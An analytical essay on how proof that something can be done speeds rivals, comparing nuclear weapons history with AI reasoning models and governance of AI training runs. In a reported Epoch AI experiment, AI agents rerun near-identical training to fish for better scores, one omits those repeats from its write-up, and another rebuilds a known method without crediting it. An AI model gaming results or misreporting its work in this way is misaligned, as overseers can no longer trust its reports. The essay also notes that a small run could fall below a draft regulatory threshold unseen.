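If funders put a project's chance of success at 20%, the result has to be worth more than five times the cost to justify the project. Once a rival has succeeded and they raise the chance to 90%, it has to be worth only about 1.1 times the cost. The engineers still have to find out how to do it, and an outline of the method helps them more than knowing that it can be done, because it shortens the search. If only one of five approaches works, a team that tries them in random order will need three attempts on average, while a team with an outline will start with the right one.

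### Hiroshima, the Smyth Report and the spies

By the end of summer 1945, the Soviet Union had all three kinds of knowledge about the atomic bomb. Its physicists were already convinced before Hiroshima that a bomb was possible, because spies had been reporting on British and American work since 1941 and a small Soviet project was under way. Hiroshima had more effect on Stalin, who then called for a crash programme, according to the Nuclear Museum's biography of the chief designer, Yuli Khariton. Hundreds of institutes, design bureaus and factories eventually took part.

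On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, General Leslie Groves released the US government's official history of its bomb project, written by the physicist Henry Smyth. The government's document office sold copies, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The Smyth Report* (2011). Smyth explained that the United States had made plutonium in reactors and enriched uranium by several methods, but he left out implosion, the technique of squeezing a plutonium core with explosives. Groves insisted that the book gave away nothing important. Some critics replied that the outline was the valuable part, since anyone who started from it would discover the details along the way.

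Soviet translators quickly produced a careful Russian edition. They had compared the first printing, of about 1,000 copies, with the later Princeton University Press edition and noticed the differences. If a censor cuts a sentence between editions, a reader who has both can guess that the sentence was important.

Spies gave the Soviet Union full instructions, above all Klaus Fuchs's description of the plutonium bomb. How much these helped is disputed, mostly by people whose own reputations are at stake. In *The Khariton version*, Khariton and Smirnov rejected the claim that Soviet intelligence, rather than Soviet physicists, was responsible for the first Soviet bomb. The Russian intelligence service admitted that Soviet scientists had used stolen information, but even it said that the physicists had done most of the work. One of its senior officials said a bomb was too complicated to "look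 at and copy, just like that" (The Moscow Times, *Ex KGB*). Mark Kramer, a Harvard historian, thought that espionage had helped Soviet scientists much more than they were willing to admit, by pointing them in the right direction and sparing them false leads (quoted in The Moscow Times, 2019).

Kramer and Khariton may both be right. Khariton's team had to repeat the calculations and experiments even though they had Fuchs's description, so they seem to have used it partly as a very good outline.

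The Soviet Union tested a copy of the American bomb in 1949 and a lighter, more powerful design of its own in 1951. The historian David Holloway judged that without intelligence it could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952, which would mean that spying saved two or three years. The Federation of American Scientists argued in 1994 that the wartime scientists had known the Soviet Union would eventually get the bomb, "with or without espionage", once the weapon's existence became known. But knowing that a bomb is possible does not by itself lead a country to build one, since every government has known it since August 1945 and most have never tried.

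### The proposal to forgo the first hydrogen bomb test

In 1952 a panel of American advisers suggested that the United States postpone testing its first thermonuclear device and propose to the Soviet Union that neither country ever test one. Secretary of State Dean Acheson had appointed the panel to consider disarmament. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, led it, and its members included Vannevar Bush, who had run American science during the war, and Allen Dulles of the CIA.

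Bush thought such an agreement would be "self-policing", because each side could detect a large thermonuclear explosion from abroad without inspectors. If the Soviet Union cheated, the United States could soon explode its own device, which was almost ready. This was an early form of the argument that a country can recover from a rival's test if it detects it, and it depended on the United States having already done most of the work on its own device.

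The advisers also had to consider that an American test would prove to the Soviet Union that a hydrogen bomb was possible. The explosion would send radioactive debris around the world, and Soviet scientists might be able to work out from it how the device functioned. Opponents of delay answered that Soviet scientists were probably working on the same weapon anyway. President Truman let the test go ahead, and on 1 November 1952 the device, called Mike, yielded about 10 megatons.

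Mike's debris did contain a clue to its design. American chemists found two new elements in it, einsteinium and fermium, which form when a uranium nucleus absorbs many neutrons almost at once. That requires an extremely dense burst of neutrons, which suggests that the designers had compressed the fusion fuel very strongly. The American design depended on this compression. In 1990 Daniel Hirsch and William Mathews argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that Soviet scientists could have inferred the compression from the fallout.

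In a lecture described in *Soviet scientists speak out*, the Soviet designers Khariton and Smirnov disputed Western claims about the origins of the Soviet hydrogen bomb. Andrei Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that he and a colleague collected boxes of fresh snow after the Mike test to look for traces of it, but a chemist absent-mindedly poured the concentrated sample down the drain. This suggests that the Soviet Union was not yet good enough at collecting and analysing debris. The debris itself may still have been informative, since American scientists learned a lot from Soviet debris nine years later.

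The Soviet Union tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955, three years after the American Mike test. Britain succeeded in 1957, China in 1967 and France in 1968. All of them knew from 1952 that such a weapon was possible, so the differences in timing must have come from something else, such as money, priorities, talent or hints about the design.

France's case suggests that a brief confirmation of a design's outline can help more than years of knowing that a weapon is possible. By 1967, France had been testing fission weapons for seven years and had known for fifteen that a hydrogen bomb could be built, but it had not found the right design. According to the French weapons designer Pierre Billaud, a senior British official then let the French know that an idea one of their own physicists had already proposed was the right one. France tested a hydrogen bomb in August 1968. However,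 the French had already done much of the groundwork before they received the hint.

Forgoing the Mike test probably would not have stopped the Soviet programme. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb that burned some fusion fuel, based on ideas its physicists had developed since 1948. Sakharov believed that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. The proposal to forgo the test, which nobody tried, might still have delayed the much more powerful two-stage weapon.

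### Reasoning models after o1

The closest parallel in AI is OpenAI's release on 12 September 2024 of a preview of o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI disclosed that it had trained o1 by reinforcement learning. It also published charts showing that the model's scores rose with more of this training and with more time spent on each answer. Competitors therefore had proof that the approach worked and a rough outline of it. OpenAI hid the raw reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

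Other developers released similar models within weeks or months.

| Date | Release | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek's R1-Lite-Preview | 69 |
| 28 November 2024 | Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview | 77 |
| 19 December 2024 | Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 98 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, with downloadable weights | 130 |

The last interval matches a later measurement in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which found that DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind the first proprietary model with the same score on a general index of ability. But models with the same score may not be equally useful. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) said that no one had used R1 for economically valuable work. It also warned against judging models from different years by one set of benchmarks, because every benchmark reflects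 the period in which it was made.

Other companies had reasoning models about four months after o1, but they had probably done much of the work before it came out. In February 2024, seven months before o1, DeepSeek published the reinforcement learning algorithm that it later used for R1, and the press had reported rumours of OpenAI's project in November 2023. For these companies, o1 may have made an existing line of research the top priority, as Hiroshima did for Stalin.

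DeepSeek then published much fuller instructions along with R1's weights. Its report explained that rewarding a model for correct final answers to mathematical and programming problems could be enough to make it reason at length. Within weeks, small groups reproduced the effect on small models, some for very little money. By the middle of 2025, Alibaba had released Qwen3 and MiniMax had released MiniMax-M1, both listed in Lambert's (2026) timeline of open-weight models in *Open Language Models*. The small groups had an easier task than DeepSeek because they were not trying to match the best model, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much the instructions helped. Even so, a group that could never have worked out the method from o1's charts could follow DeepSeek's report.

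### How far behind the followers are

The gap between the best proprietary models and the best open-weight models, whose weights can be downloaded, is a rough measure of how quickly others match a demonstrated result. Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available proprietary model first had an equal or higher score to the open-weight model's release. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it was released on 4 November 2026. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

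The gap seems to be wider in cybersecurity. Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index was GLM-5.3, made by the Chinese company Z.ai. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put its score at 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171 by then. Mantell and Stewart cautioned that some of the scores came from only a few tests.

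The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a similar result in its own tests. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on narrow cybersecurity tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. On other tests it was closer to Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The gap between open-weight and frontier models had shrunk from 6–10 months to 4–7 months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

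| Measured by | Subject | Best open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
| Epoch AI | General ability | Various, since January 2026 | Four months on average |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | Six to seven months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | Four to seven months |

None of these gaps isolates the effect of demonstrated feasibility. The developers of open-weight models also read published research, hire people from other companies and, according to American agencies, distil American models on a large scale. They do plenty of research of their own as well. To find the effect of the news alone, one would have to know

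time saved by the news = time needed without it − time needed with the news and nothing else.

Nobody has observed either quantity on the right. The measured gap is the time a developer needed with the news, the publications, the new staff and the distilled answers together, and part of its work may predate the news. If the gap is three months, all this help saved the developer one month if it would have needed four months on its own, but nearly four years if it would have needed four years.

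The starting date is uncertain too. Raschka pointed out that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. If so, the gap is shorter than the followers' actual lag in research. This matters less for judging the effect of demonstrated feasibility, because outsiders could not learn from a success they had not heard of.

Under a ban, developers could no longer publish their methods or distil a violator's model openly, and they would have few chips for large runs. Catching up with the violator would probably take longer than the three to seven months of 2026. But most of these obstacles would not slow news of the breach, which would spread as soon as somebody announced it.

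### An experiment on rediscovering a method

An experiment by Epoch AI came closer to separating what a developer knows from what it can do. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how AI agents tried to rediscover a training method that human researchers had recently published. The method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), uses a model's previous mistakes to train it further. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access, and was asked to invent a method that would beat a strong existing one.

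On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the existing method. But its version made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of time. Even this smaller gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both agents also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol left its repeats out of its write-up.

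GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which came out while Epoch AI was finishing the study, did better than the older models, but neither matched the original SDPO. Both showed signs of having memorised the SDPO paper during training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 also tried to build SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments.

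This suggests that knowing a method helps, but the experiment cannot show how much. Astra knew about SDPO and was also a newer and generally more capable model than Sol, so

difference in scores = effect of knowing the method + effect of being a better model.

Nobody can reliably test Astra without its knowledge of SDPO, because unlearning often leaves the information in the weights. Epoch AI instead gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, which is a fairer comparison because the model stays the same. Even with the paper, Fable 5 did not match the original result.

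Full instructions were therefore not enough for any of these agents. Owen and Bye concluded that progress is limited by carrying out ideas as well as by coming up with them, much as the British bomb designers found when they worked from their own manual. This was one experiment on one method, and a good human team might have done better with the same paper. Owen and Bye also stressed how fast the models were improving. As models become more capable, an outsider will need less detail to reproduce somebody else's success.

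If the chips were H100s, 3,000 chip-hours would come to about 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP at their rated speed, or about 4 × 10^21 at a realistic 35% of that speed. The lower figure is below the 10^22 FLOP at which the MIRI draft starts to require approval. Someone who had heard of a new method could therefore try to reproduce it on a small scale without any inspector seeing the run, although the draft would forbid the research.

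### Whether to expose a violation

A government that discovers a prohibited training run has to decide whether to announce it. Announcing it may help the government punish the violator, but it also reveals the violator's success to everyone who might want to repeat it.

Carnegie and Carson (2018), in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, studied how American leaders handled the same kind of choice over secret nuclear weapons programmes. They described two ways publicity can weaken a rule. Other governments may conclude that violations are common and that breaking the rule will do little harm to their reputation. Or a neighbour may feel threatened by a particular violator and want the same weapons to defend itself.

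Their formal model can be put in a simplified form. Suppose a country would gain b from having nuclear weapons, plus a further d if its rival had them, and would lose Ω by breaking the rule. If it thinks there is a chance r that the rival has secretly broken the rule, it keeps to the rule as long as

b + rd < Ω.

Once a country is certain about its rival, r is 1, and it breaks the rule if b + d is greater than Ω. Secrecy therefore works only on countries that would arm if they were certain but not if they only suspected, and it stops working when rumours bring r close to 1. In the model, the enforcing state keeps quiet if it cannot make the violator back down and publicity would lead others to follow. Otherwise it speaks out.

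American behaviour largely fitted this prediction. The United States concealed what it knew about five of 13 programmes: those of Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and, before 1990, Iraq. In each case, American officials thought that the violator was unlikely to give way and that other countries might follow. They publicised South Korea's programme because they expected pressure to work, and South Korea suspended it in 1976. They did not expect Brazil to give way, but they publicised its programme because they saw little risk that other countries would follow.

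Israel is the clearest case. By 1969 the United States had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon, and President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir agreed to keep its status secret. Henry Kissinger wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". American officials hoped secrecy would delay other countries' weapons by at least five to ten years. *The New York Times* published the story in 1970, but without official confirmation other governments could still treat it as only a suspicion.

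Carnegie and Carson argued that alliances alone don't explain which nuclear programmes the United States concealed, because it exposed the programme of South Korea, an ally, and concealed those of India and Iraq, which were not allies. Their evidence concerns what American leaders believed and did, but it doesn't establish that concealment stopped anyone from building a bomb.

With AI there would be a further reason for secrecy. A successful prohibited training run might prove something nobody else knew, for example that a certain amount of computation is enough for an AI to do the work of a whole research laboratory. Developers who learned of this might then start a run they would otherwise have considered a waste of money. The United States had no such reason to hide Israel's weapon, since everyone, including Egypt, already knew that atomic bombs were possible.

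Governments would also have more control over news of a prohibited training run than over news of a nuclear test. Seismologists around the world can detect a large nuclear test, and North Korea announced its own tests. A training run produces no seismic signal, so an intelligence agency might be the only outsider to know about it.

The case for publicity is still strong. States that keep a ban need to know that others keep it too, and Carnegie and Carson acknowledged that these states may suspect hidden violations if they know the enforcer sometimes conceals them. Sanctions need the support of other governments, many of which will want to see evidence first. A secret punishment cannot deter anyone else. People who must defend against the model also need warning. AISI made a similar point about cybersecurity, where defenders have only a few months to prepare before abilities of the leading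 closed models become available without safeguards.

A government could try to get the benefits of both publicity and secrecy by announcing the violation and the penalty while keeping the model's abilities, the size of the run and the methods secret. This might work for a while, although an unusually harsh penalty would suggest that the run had succeeded. It would fail if the violator boasted or published the weights. Most AI developers already expect a larger training run to produce a more capable model, so news that one had done so would probably change few plans. An outline of a new method could change many more, so a government should try hardest to keep that out of its announcement.
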